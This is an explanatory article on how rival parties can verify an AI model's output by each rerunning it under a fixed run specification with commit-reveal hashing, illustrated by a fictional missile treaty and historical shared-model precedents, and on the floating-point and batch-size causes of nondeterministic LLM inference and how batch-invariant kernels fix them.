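# Rerunning the Same AI Model as a Way for Rivals to Check Each Other

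## What does it mean for rivals to check each other by rerunning the same model?

Mutual rerunning is a way for parties who distrust each other to settle what an AI model outputs for a given input. Each party runs the same model on the same input, on computers it controls, and the parties compare their results. If the results are identical, nobody has to take a rival's word for them. The method requires no inspectors or special chips, but it works only if honest runs agree, and with ordinary AI software they often do not. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) points out that a model may answer the same question differently on two occasions even when the model has not changed.

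Parties can rerun a model's training as well as its use. Rerunning its use is simpler, and an example from arms control shows how it works.

### A missile limit

Suppose State A and State B have signed a treaty that limits each to 300 missiles in silos, and State A suspects State B of exceeding the limit. Both states have the full set of evidence, several thousand written reports that each record what a satellite or seismic station detected at a certain place and hour. Neither state accepts the other's analysts, but they have agreed on an AI model that will read the reports and determine whether State B broke the limit last year. Each state runs the model at home, publishes a hash of the output (a short fingerprint of the text), and only then reveals the output.

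The treaty is fictional, but arms control researchers take a similar setting seriously. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes how a state could commit to a limit on silo-based missiles and periodically show that silos are empty. The evidence would be cryptographically protected declarations and satellite images, and a public source of random numbers would help select the silos. The example adds an AI model that reads the evidence.

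A language model is a program together with its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Even a small one has more than a billion weights. Inference means running the trained model on an input to get an output. The program splits the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions to produce a score for every token that could come next. A rule then picks one token based on the scores, and the program adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next token. Since each token depends on all the tokens before it, two runs that first differ at the tenth token may have little in common by the hundredth.

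### Why each side commits before it reveals

The simplest way to compare outputs would be for State A to announce its result and for State B to reply, but whoever speaks second can fit the answer to what the other has said. *Coin flipping* (Blum, 1981) illustrates this problem with Alice and Bob, who have divorced, live in different cities, and want to decide by telephone who gets the car. If Bob calls heads, Alice can report that the coin came up tails, whatever it shows.

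State B could abuse the second turn in two ways. It could make up a different output and blame the difference on the computers, or it could repeat State A's text without running the model, which would make the match worthless. Laziness alone can lead a checker to skip the run. *VeriLLM* (2025), a design for checking inference on a network of computers with many owners, describes how checkers are tempted to approve results without doing the computation because most runs are honest.

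Hashes remove the advantage of going second. A hash function turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length, typically 256 or 512 bits. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes the two properties that matter between rival states. Nobody can feasibly work back from a hash to a file that produces it, or construct two different files with the same hash. For a hash of n bits, trial and error takes about 2^n attempts for the first task and about 2^(n/2) for the second. With 256 bits, even the easier task takes about 2^128 attempts, a 39-digit number.

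A state that publishes the hash of its output has therefore made a commitment. Cryptographers require a commitment to be hiding, meaning that the other side learns nothing about the content, and binding, meaning that the committing side can no longer change it (Liskov, Lysyanskaya and colleagues, *Mutually Independent Commitment*).

Hashing an output by itself does not hide a short answer. If the output is either "breach" or "no breach", State B can hash both phrases and see which hash matches. Keybase's *cryptographic coin flipping* addresses the same weakness in a coin toss by having every player add a random 32-byte secret before hashing. The states need such a secret even if the model writes ten pages, because State B has the model too. It could run the model, hash its own output, and learn whether the two outputs match before committing to anything.

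There is also a cruder trick, which Liskov and colleagues describe: the second party submits a copy of the first party's commitment, waits for the first party to reveal what is inside, and then claims to have committed to the same thing. An exact copy is easy to spot, but some commitment schemes let the copier disguise it. Reversing the order for the reveal defeats the trick, since a copier cannot open a commitment whose content it does not yet know. The whole exchange then runs as follows:

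1. Each state runs the model and adds a fresh random number to the output.
2. State A publishes the hash of the resulting file, and State B then publishes its own.
3. State B reveals its file, and State A checks it against the published hash.
4. State A reveals its file, and State B does the same check.
5. The states compare the two outputs.

State A can still refuse to continue after step 3, once it knows whether the outputs match. Liskov and colleagues acknowledge that no commitment scheme prevents this, and they suggest treating a refusal the same way as an invalid commitment. In their example of a sealed-bid auction, a bidder who refuses to open a bid pays a large penalty. The treaty would need a comparable rule for a state that refuses to continue.

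Rivals may also distrust each other's hash functions, and some functions have failed. Researchers produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older standard, as cryptographers had expected for years. Philippe and colleagues propose that each side name a function it trusts and that the parties combine the two so that the result is secure if either one is. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, do this for a system that would track American and Russian warheads, pairing the American SHA family with the Russian GOST family. Their team showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

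### The run specification

Exchanging hashes is useful only if two honest states would get the same output. They therefore have to fix in advance everything that can affect the output, and the full list is called the run specification.

| Part | What the two states fix in the missile example |
|---|---|
| Weights | One file, which both states hash to confirm that they hold the same copy |
| Program | The exact versions of the software that runs the model and of the libraries beneath it |
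| Input | The sensor reports, in a set order and format |
| Prompt | The exact wording of the question and instructions |
| Rule for choosing tokens | Always the top-scoring token, or a random draw weighted by the scores |
| Random seed | The number that starts any random draws, and the method that turns it into draws |
| Arithmetic | The precision of the numbers and the order in which long sums are added |

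Leaving out any one of these spoils the comparison. For example, if the prompts differ, with State A asking whether the reports show a breach and State B asking whether they prove one beyond doubt, the model may well answer yes to State A and no to State B even though neither state has cheated.

The seed matters whenever the rule for choosing tokens involves chance. Computers produce "random" numbers by a fixed recipe from a starting value, the seed, so two parties with the same recipe and seed get the same draws. With different seeds, one run might continue a sentence with "probably" and the other with "possibly", and the rest of each text would depend on that choice. The same seed can also give different draws if the recipes differ. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) note in *OPEN-1B*, a project to train a language model that outsiders can check step by step, that an ordinary processor,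 an NVIDIA chip and an Apple chip produce three different sequences from one seed.

Software versions are the easiest part to overlook. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), the documentation for a widely used AI library, does not guarantee fully reproducible results across releases, or even across individual changes to the code. NVIDIA's *cuBLAS* (2026), which documents the chip maker's library for matrix arithmetic on its chips, similarly warns that results may change from one version to the next because the implementation may change. If State A installs an update in March and State B waits until April, they may get different outputs from the same weights and prompt.

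In all of these cases the mismatch has an innocent explanation. A state that tampered with its run can offer the same explanation, and its rival has no way to refute it, so the mismatch is not evidence of tampering.

The two states should agree on the prompt before the reports exist, or at least before anyone can run the model on them. Otherwise, since both states have the model, either could privately try hundreds of prompts on the reports and then argue for the wording whose answer it liked. They should also settle the seed by then, and neither should pick it alone. They can generate it with the coin-flipping protocol, in which each state commits to a random number, then both reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit. The result is random as long as at least one state chose its number at random and both states reveal.

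### Determinism and bitwise reproducibility

The last row of the table, arithmetic, is the hardest to fix. Computers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after nearly every operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last bits of the total. This change often has no effect on the text, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, it can decide which comes next.

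Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism from bitwise reproducibility. A computation is deterministic if it returns the same result every time on the same machine with the same setup. It is bitwise reproducible if it returns the same result, down to the last bit, on different kinds of hardware.

Determinism does not imply bitwise reproducibility. Suppose State A runs the model a hundred times on American chips and gets the same output each time, and State B also gets consistent output from a hundred runs on chips it makes itself. Both setups are deterministic, but State A's output may still differ from State B's every time because the two kinds of chip add numbers in different orders.

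One of NVIDIA's software libraries makes this an explicit choice. It offers three settings for adding up long lists of numbers, which NVIDIA's *Controlling Floating-Point Determinism in NVIDIA CCCL* (2026) compares. With the loosest setting, the total can vary slightly from run to run. The default is deterministic without being reproducible, since the total is the same on every run on one GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models) but may differ on another. The strictest setting gives the same total on any of the company's GPUs, but takes 20% to 30% longer for large sums.

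Sources use these terms differently. NVIDIA uses "determinism" for all three settings. *OPEN-1B* reserves "bitwise reproducibility" for agreement across different hardware, whereas *A novel algorithm for GPU-accelerated particle-mesh interactions implemented in the QUOKKA code* (2025), on a physics simulation, applies "bitwise-reproducible" to repeated runs on the same hardware. Whether results match across different hardware matters to rivals because each insists on machines it trusts, and those are unlikely to be the same machines. Determinism is enough for a state to check itself, but to check each other, states need either identical hardware or bitwise reproducibility across different hardware.

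### Mutual rerunning and private replay

In the missile example, both states hold everything: the weights, reports, prompt and program. Much of the writing on AI verification concerns a different arrangement based on rerunning, called private replay here. One party, the prover, has run something on its own machines, using weights or data that it will not hand over, and has declared what it ran. Another party, the verifier, wants to check that declaration.

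*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one version, in which the operator of a data centre records enough about each job to repeat it. For a training run, this means the data, the settings, the random seed and copies of the weights saved along the way. A facility that both sides trust then reruns parts of the job and reports only whether the results match the record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which devices on the data centre's cables hash all traffic in and out, and the verifier can later pick hashes and call for a replay of the work behind them.

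States that rerun an agreed model want a common answer to a question they both care about, such as whether State B broke the limit, whereas a verifier that calls for a replay wants to know whether the prover told the truth about its own past activity. With mutual rerunning, each state has to trust only its own machines. Private replay requires both sides to trust a shared facility not to leak their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart consider hard to achieve.

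There can still be a prover and a verifier when a model's weights are public. *TOPLOC* (2025) presents a method for customers who pay a company to run a freely available model and cannot tell whether the company has altered it. Anyone can download the weights, but the run took place on the company's machines, so the company is the prover and the customer is the verifier. In a mixed case, the states could agree on the model but keep some of the sensor reports secret. Scher and Thiergart suggest that both sides could then use an AI system they trust to process the sensitive material and output only a harmless final result.

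### What a match supports

When the two outputs in the missile example are identical, the match supports only the claim that this program gives this output on this input. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) calls a prover's declaration to a verifier faithful if running the declared computation produces the claimed result. It separately defines uniqueness, which holds if nobody could in practice have produced a faithful declaration without running the computation. Committing first partly establishes uniqueness between the two states, because a state that had skipped the run would have had to guess the output or get it some other way.

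State B's own run is enough to show it what the model outputs. Comparing that output with State A's also binds State A to the same text, so State A cannot later produce another version. The comparison is also likely to reveal, through a mismatch, a fault in either state's machines that the state might never have noticed on its own.

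## Who has already settled questions with a computer model that every party can run?

For decades, governments with opposed interests have relied on shared computations to watch for nuclear tests, divide up cuts in air pollution and negotiate the financial terms of deep-sea mining. In each case, specialists could examine the measurements and equations behind the computation. More recently, the company Gensyn has offered to settle bets with an AI model whose rulings the bettors can rerun.

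### Nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It has 187 signatories but is not yet in force, because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. A preparatory organisation, the CTBTO, already runs the treaty's monitoring network. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 293 certified stations out of a planned 321. Some record vibrations in the ground, the oceans and the atmosphere, and others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The stations send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna, where software detects and locates possible events and human analysts review the results.

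The treaty's protocol, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, gives every member state equal access to all the data, raw or processed. The data centre screens out events that look like earthquakes or ordinary blasting, and its bulletins score how well each event fits the screening criteria, but the protocol leaves "final judgements" about the nature of any event to the states. A state can ask the centre to apply the state's own screening criteria or to install software the state has written. The results then count as the state's product, not the centre's.

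States can also do the analysis themselves with NDC-in-a-Box, a software package that the CTBTO gives them (NDC stands for national data centre). Villagran-Herrera of the CTBTO says it "can replicate the results of the IDC", the centre in Vienna. According to CTBTO slides from 2025, states can also combine the network's data with data from other sources. The CTBTO restricts the package to people whom member states designate. Some states also lacked the means to use it. Under a programme that began in 2022, 17 states have set up or revived a national data centre and 19 have received equipment.

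This arrangement comes close to mutual rerunning, because each state can run the same software on the same data on its own machines. One difference is that human analysts do part of the work in Vienna, so a state could reproduce the centre's final bulletin only if its own analysts made the same decisions.

### The events of 22 June 2020

States that share data and software can still disagree about a lot, as a recent accusation against China shows. In February 2026, a senior US official told a disarmament conference that China had secretly tested nuclear weapons, including one test on 22 June 2020 (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). China called the accusation groundless.

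That same day, the CTBTO responded that its stations had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the date of the alleged test, according to *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a commentary from the Japan Institute of International Affairs. Eleven days later, the CTBTO (2026) added that its network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. The network can identify nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. Both events were far below that level, so the CTBTO could not confidently assess their cause from these data alone.

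Christopher Yeaw of the US State Department drew a firmer conclusion from a magnitude 2.75 signal that a station in Kazakhstan had picked up. He traced it to Lop Nur, China's main test site, about 450 miles from the station, and saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion, according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). But JIIA points out that the coordinates the CTBTO published are well over 100 kilometres from the test site.

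NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, also examined the signal. It found that the compressional waves were strong relative to the shear waves, which can indicate an explosion. But it warned that earthquakes can produce the same pattern, particularly when the observations come from a single good station. It concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

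The size of the signal does not settle the matter either, because a muffled test and a small earthquake would both produce a weak signal. The United States alleges that China muffled its tests by setting off the explosions in large underground cavities. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which found that doing this in rock could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. A 200-tonne explosion would then look like one of 5 to 10 tonnes.

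Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, re-examined that day's events by comparing the shapes of seismic waves. Kitov starts from three possibilities: a test took place but was too small for the network to detect, the data centre missed it, or nothing happened. Newer methods may help narrow these down, but rerunning the centre's existing software would not, because every state would get the same weak signal and still have to decide what caused it.

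The United States has since pursued the question by other means. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) cites a September 2026 Wall Street Journal report of quiet US talks with China about its nuclear arsenal, amid doubts about its compliance with the test ban. Days later the United States set off an underground chemical explosion to improve its ability to detect small nuclear ones, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

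### Acid rain

European governments went further in the 1990s and based treaty obligations on the results of a model called RAINS. It dealt with pollution that crosses borders, such as sulphur dioxide that leaves a power station in one country and falls as acid rain in another. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, began building the model in 1983. Scientific organisations on both sides of the Iron Curtain funded the institute, and its researchers came from many countries.

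*How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems* (Hordijk and Amann, 2007) describes how the model worked. One part estimated each country's emissions and the cost of reducing them, another calculated where the wind would carry the pollution, and a third estimated the harm where it landed. Users could enter a planned policy to see its effects, or an environmental target to find the cheapest way to reach it.

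In 1985, governments agreed that each country would cut its sulphur emissions by 30%. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* notes that they reached this agreement without an integrated model. For the next agreement, negotiators at first planned a uniform cut of 60%.

RAINS gave negotiators a reason to set different cuts for different countries. A tonne of sulphur does more harm on granite soils than on limestone soils, which neutralise acid well. Scientists expressed this as a critical load, the amount of acid an ecosystem can take each year without long-term damage. In 1992 the negotiators asked IIASA to analyse several scenarios. In one, the share of ecosystems receiving more sulphur than their critical load would fall from 30% in 1990 to 7%. With minor changes, that scenario became the basis of the Oslo Protocol, which 33 governments agreed to in 1994. Hordijk and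 Amann estimate the saving over equal cuts at several billion euros a year. A 1999 agreement extended the approach to four pollutants, and IIASA reports that negotiators used a successor model, GAINS, when they revised that agreement in 2012.

Running the model could not settle whether unequal cuts were fair. A uniform cut at least looks fair, whereas unequal cuts require some industries to pay more than their competitors abroad. Hordijk and Amann write that negotiators accepted them only gradually. The governments also had to choose the target themselves, because a model that finds the cheapest way to meet a target cannot determine how much environmental damage is acceptable.

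IIASA ran the scenarios for the negotiators. Governments did not each run the model and compare results, although the institute later put it online and national experts used it for their own purposes. Hordijk and Amann attribute the governments' trust instead to the international team and to bilateral sessions in which the institute reviewed the input data with countries. They think governments would have been suspicious of a model built only by Russian or only by Swedish researchers. Both led work on RAINS, so they are not neutral judges of its influence, but their explanation is plausible. A government that doubted a result could check the figures for its own power stations and soils, which it probably knew better than anyone else.

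### Deep-sea mining

In the 1970s, negotiators at the United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea had to agree on what mining companies would pay to extract minerals from the seabed beyond national waters. Some people valued those minerals at hundreds of billions of dollars, but the costs of mining them were uncertain. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built a cost model of deep-sea mining, which became part of the negotiations.

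*The computer as mediator* (Sebenius, 1982) examines this case and three others in which models were used in policy negotiations. Sebenius argues that a model can act somewhat like a mediator if it appears independent and credible. The parties can test their proposals on it and discover terms that benefit both. It also helps them save face, because a negotiator can be "convinced" by a calculation without "conceding" anything to an opponent. In the missile treaty, State B might likewise find it easier to accept the finding of a model it helped to choose than an accusation from State A.

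The negotiators reached a detailed agreement on the finances of mining, but the United States then rejected the results of the negotiations, which Sebenius (1984) analyses in *Negotiating the Law of the Sea*. A shared model can help to settle what a mine would earn under a given set of fees, but a government may object to the whole arrangement for other reasons. Sebenius acknowledges in his earlier article that the kind of reasoning used in a model may be irrelevant where basic values or ideologies clash.

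### An AI model as the judge

Gensyn's system, called Judge, is closer to the missile example because its rulings come from an AI model. Developers already use AI models to grade the answers of other models. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* objects that most of these graders are closed services whose owners can update them without notice, so nobody can reliably repeat a ruling. With Judge, several computer owners who need not trust each other run the same model on the same task. If their results differ, the dispute protocol presented in *Verde (2025)* finds the step at which they diverged. Gensyn says its software also makes honest runs match bit for bit on different devices.

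Gensyn first applied Judge to a game. AI models bet on the answer to a reasoning problem as the evidence comes out piece by piece, and earlier correct bets pay more. At the end, Judge evaluates all the evidence and decides which answer wins. The stakes are far lower than in arms control, but the bettors have opposed interests, and a loser who suspects the operator of cheating can check the ruling.

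The company has also released a more general tool for rerunning models. *Introducing REE*, by Ortega, Decker and Boneville, describes a package that runs any of more than 40 open models and produces a receipt tying the output to the model, prompt and settings. A recipient can quickly check that nobody has altered the receipt, but to test whether the model really produced the output, they have to rerun the job on their own hardware and see whether the output is the same.

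Unlike the hashes that State A and State B exchange first, a receipt reveals the answer, so a second party could copy it instead of rerunning the model. This risk matters little to a bettor who reruns a ruling for their own benefit.

Ortega and colleagues write that the receipt is "not a lie detector", since it cannot establish that the prompt was truthful or that the model was correct. If someone had slipped forged sensor reports into the missile evidence, both states would still get matching outputs. Most of what is known about Judge comes from Gensyn, which lists it as an application on its test network. The company's descriptions do not include a real dispute that Judge has settled, so it is an example of a working design more than of rivals accepting a verdict.

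### What the parties could argue about

People who disliked a result from the older models could find out where it came from, which they can't do with Judge. Suppose RAINS had required a country to make expensive cuts because its sulphur fell on a forest recorded as having granite soil. If the soil actually came from limestone, the forest's government could send in samples, the modellers could correct the critical load, and everyone could see how the required cuts changed. Delegations could also challenge the equations, for example by asking a meteorologist whether the wind really carried sulphur that far.

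The dispute about June 2020 was not resolved in this way, but the experts could say what they disagreed about. NORSAR identified the feature of the signal that suggested an explosion and explained why it was not conclusive.

A language model is a neural network, and its weights do not correspond to soils, winds or missile silos in any way a delegate could look up. State B can read every weight and repeat every multiplication. If the model's answer is that State B broke the limit, State B can dispute the sensor reports or the wording of the prompt, but it cannot show that a particular weight is wrong. A rerun confirms that the model gave this answer, but neither state can use it to contest the reasoning behind the answer.

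The CTBTO has been cautious in using machine learning. In 2025 its member states' expert body approved a program called NET-VISA, which combines signals from many stations into a list of likely events. Human analysts will start from this list and can still correct it before the centre issues its reviewed bulletin. The two states in the missile example could similarly use the agreed model to pick out the reports that most suggest a breach, and leave the judgment about those reports to people.

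## Why does the same model give different outputs on the same input, and how is that fixed on one kind of chip?

Suppose State A and State B agree that the model should always pick the token with the highest score, a rule called greedy decoding or "temperature zero". This removes random choice, but the two runs can still produce different text. Chips round the result of each addition, so the total can change with the order in which they add. That order depends on how many requests the chips are processing, how many chips share the work and which software they run. On one type of chip, engineers can now fix the order and get identical bits. This slows the model, though the slowdown has shrunk considerably since 2025.

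### Why the order of addition matters

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, starts with a two-line example. A computer evaluates (0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20 as 0, but 0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20) as 0.1. The number 1e20 is a 1 followed by 20 zeros, and the computer keeps only about 16 significant digits, so adding 0.1 to 1e20 leaves it unchanged. If the computer subtracts the two large numbers first, it gets 0, and adding 0.1 then gives 0.1.

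Floating-point addition is not associative, meaning (a + b) + c may not equal a + (b + c). This also happens with less extreme numbers. He took eight numbers between -1 and 1 whose exact sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals.

AI models are more exposed to this problem than most software because they usually store numbers in short formats that save memory and time. The most common one, BF16, uses 16 bits, only seven of which hold the digits after the leading 1. The numbers it can represent are therefore far apart. For example, it can store 12 and 12.0625 but nothing in between. The gaps also widen as the numbers grow. According to *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.008 apart between 1 and 2, and 8 apart between 1,024 and 2,048.

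Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show how the order of addition changes the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. If the two small numbers are added first, they make 0.0043. That is more than half the gap between 1 and the next BF16 number, so adding 1 gives about 1.0078. If the 1 comes first, each small number is less than half the gap and is lost to rounding, so the total stays at 1.

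Chips usually add in a more precise format, FP32, and round to BF16 only when they store the result. This rounding normally removes tiny differences in the FP32 total. But if the total is almost exactly halfway between two neighboring BF16 numbers, a tiny difference determines which one the chip stores, so the stored results differ by a full BF16 step.

### From one rounding to a different text

Each layer of a model works on the rounded results of the layer before, so a small discrepancy can grow from layer to layer. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) ran a 22-layer model in BF16 and in FP16, a 16-bit format with three more bits for the digits, and measured the distance between the two sets of numbers after each layer. The distance rose from 0.0021 after the first layer to 0.93 after the last, then to 4.63 after the final steps that produce the token scores. Spread over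 all the tokens in the model's vocabulary, that came to about 0.026 per score.

This was usually harmless. The leading token led the runner-up by 0.70 on average, and the first token of the answer never changed. But the output can change when the top two scores are nearly tied. Suppose that in State A's run the words "exceeded" and "observed" both score 12.0625, and the program picks "exceeded" because it comes first in the vocabulary. In State B's run, a different order of addition rounds the score of "exceeded" down to 12. The program then picks "observed", and the rest of the text explains that State B observed the limit.

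Yuan and colleagues found a near-tie of this kind in a real model. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The gap in the first run corresponds to a score difference of about 0.125, which is one or two BF16 steps for scores between 8 and 32.

In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured how often such flips happen. They had a small model predict the next token at 32,640 points in a set of texts, first with each text processed alone and then with 32 processed together. They repeated the test in three number formats on the same chip.

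| Format | Bits for the digits | Gap between neighbouring numbers from 8 to 16 | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | 0.0625 | 320 |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.0078 | 45 |
| FP32 | 23 | 0.000001 | 0 |

The smallest changes they observed in the top token's lead matched these gaps. In a separate FP16 test, every flip occurred where the two leading scores were less than 0.05 apart, as they were for about 4% of the predictions.

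Even a 1% flip rate matters, because an answer may contain thousands of tokens and one flip is enough to change its course. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) had a model answer 350 requests one at a time, then again on a server handling several at once. The two versions of an answer typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, and some agreed for all 512. But after the first differing token, most pairs had almost no further stretches in common.

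### How much accuracy and length vary

Yuan and colleagues tested four models on mathematics and programming problems, always with greedy decoding. They ran each model in 12 set-ups that combined two types of NVIDIA chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes (the number of requests the chips process together). None of these choices should affect the answer.

The worst case was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems. In BF16, its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups, or roughly three of the 30 problems. The length of its answer to the same problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. For a similar model that answers without long reasoning, the figures were 1.7 points and 211 tokens. Reasoning models write far more text, which gives a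 flip more chances to occur, and Yuan and colleagues found that their two most likely next tokens are often very close in probability.

These figures describe scores over a whole set of problems, but rivals who compare one output need to know how often the text itself changes. On another set of mathematics problems, more than 90% of the answers in BF16 differed somewhere across the 12 set-ups, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

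Using FP32 throughout is therefore a partial remedy, but it doubles both memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise, LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. With both methods, the chips can still add in different orders, but the resulting differences are so small that they rarely flip a token. This may be enough for a company that wants stable test scores, but a 2% chance that two honest runs disagree would give State A or State B an excuse for a mismatch caused by cheating.

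Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead trained small models to give their top token a larger lead over the alternatives, which reduced flips by 35% on a set of school mathematics problems. The share of answers that differed between single and grouped processing fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy dropped by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The training made near-ties rarer, but the remaining ones flipped as easily as before.

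### Thread timing or batch size

Many engineers blamed timing when a chip added the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. A GPU has many cores that work at the same time, and if several of them have to add their results to one total, they can use an operation called an atomic addition. This guarantees that every result is counted, but the cores add their results in whatever order they finish, so two runs on the same machine can give different totals. Yuan and colleagues give a similar explanation, which Thinking Machines Lab quotes and disputes.

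He's first piece of evidence is a test in which a GPU multiplied the same two large tables of BF16 numbers 1,000 times. The results were identical down to the last bit, although the GPU's cores ran in parallel. Most kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a chip, don't need atomic additions. They either let one core compute a whole sum or combine the cores' subtotals in a fixed order. He argues that a language model normally uses no atomic additions when it produces text, so a server that receives exactly the same set of requests will return exactly the same answers.

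A user cannot control the whole set of requests, though. To use a chip efficiently, a server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. With a large batch, the kernel gives each core complete sums of its own. With a small batch, that would leave many cores idle, so the kernel splits each long sum into pieces, has several cores add up the pieces, and combines the subtotals. The same request can therefore go through different additions depending on the batch size. According to He, this is the main reason nearly all online services give varying answers at temperature zero.

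He tested the explanation on Qwen3-235B, a large open model, by sending it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding. The model produced 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each. The first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's birth date of May 11, 1918, were identical in every answer. The answers first differed on his birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When he replaced the kernels with versions whose order of addition does not depend on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical.

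Other measurements support this account. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty processed every text alone a second time as a control, and no predictions changed. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran 1,319 mathematics problems through SGLang, a popular serving program, at three levels of load. With one of their models on standard settings, the text of 790 answers changed with the load, but the final result changed in only 33. If the two states in the missile treaty compared hashes of the full text, they would see a mismatch in all 790 cases.

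*Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports an exception on NVIDIA's GH200 chip, where an immediate rerun of the same computation, with nothing else changed, matched bit for bit at only 30% of positions. PyTorch's deterministic setting did not help. The cause was one of NVIDIA's kernels for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Disabling that kernel made all positions match and did not slow the model. State A and State B should therefore check that each machine reproduces its own results before they look for other causes of a mismatch.

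Atomic additions are also more common in training than in inference. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, identifies them as a typical cause of varying results in the part of training that works out how to adjust the weights. DeepSeek's engineers fixed this by having each group of cores store its subtotals separately, which are then added in a fixed order.

The simplest way to remove the effect of batch size is to process each request alone. Gond and colleagues reject this for commercial services because it wastes most of the chip's capacity. The waste matters little under a treaty that involves only one question a year, so the two states could write a batch size of one into the run specification. They would also have to specify whether and how the program splits a long prompt into chunks, and whether it may reuse stored results from an earlier request, since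 both can change the order of addition. Private replay is harder because the original run may have taken place on a busy server whose batches nobody recorded.

Testing a few cases is not enough to show whether batch size matters. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's experiments, 512-token texts gave exactly the same numbers at every batch size they tried, while 384-token texts gave the same numbers in batches of 32 as when processed singly, but not in batches of 8 or 16. The kernel library happened to choose the same method in some cases and not in others. An engineer who tested only 512-token texts would wrongly conclude that batch size has no effect.

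### The number of chips and the software version

Large models do not fit on one chip, so operators spread them over several. One common arrangement, tensor parallelism, divides each layer's weights among the chips, which puts the terms of some long sums on different chips. If one chip adds eight terms from left to right, it adds the fifth term to the total of the first four. If two chips share the sum, each adds four terms before they combine the subtotals, so the fifth term is added to the sixth first.

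Kernels whose results don't depend on batch size do not solve this problem. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) gave models the same prompts in 12 set-ups, which combined one, two, four or eight chips with three batch sizes. With ordinary software, Qwen3-8B produced 12 different outputs per competition problem on average, one for every set-up. With kernels like those He wrote, it still produced about eight. Changing only the number of chips shifted its accuracy on these problems by more than 4 points.

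How the operator divides the model between chips can affect the result. Zhang and colleagues note that the result stays the same if each chip holds complete layers and passes its output to the next chip, because no sum is then split between chips.

Changing a software version can change the output even when the chip, the batch and the number of chips stay the same, so the run specification has to fix software versions too. For example, a new version may replace one correct method of computing attention with another. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) compares two such methods in BF16. A textbook method rounds its intermediate results to 16 bits, while a faster method keeps them in FP32 until the end. The two methods produced a different token on 8% of prompts.

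### How a batch-invariant kernel works

A kernel is batch-invariant if a request's result does not depend on how many other requests the chip processes with it. To achieve this, engineers must fix the order of every sum within a request. The numbers in the other requests do not affect the result, because the model never adds them to this request's numbers. He's post identifies three operations in a language model that use such sums.

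The easiest operation to fix is normalisation, which rescales the numbers for each token to a standard size. The kernel always assigns all the numbers for one token to one core, even when the batch is so small that other cores are idle.

Matrix multiplication takes most of the computing time. Ordinary libraries contain many kernels for it and choose one based on the shapes of the matrices. He's version uses one kernel with the same settings for every shape and never splits a sum between cores.

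Attention is the hardest operation to make consistent because its sums run over all the earlier tokens, so they grow with the text. Computing a very long sum on one core would be slow, so the kernel has to split it into pieces. In ordinary kernels, the number of pieces depends on how many are needed to keep all the cores busy. A sum over 1,000 earlier tokens might be split into four pieces of 250 at one moment and two pieces of 500 at another. Horace He instead kept the piece size constant. With a size of 256, 1,000 tokens are always split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whatever else the chip is doing.

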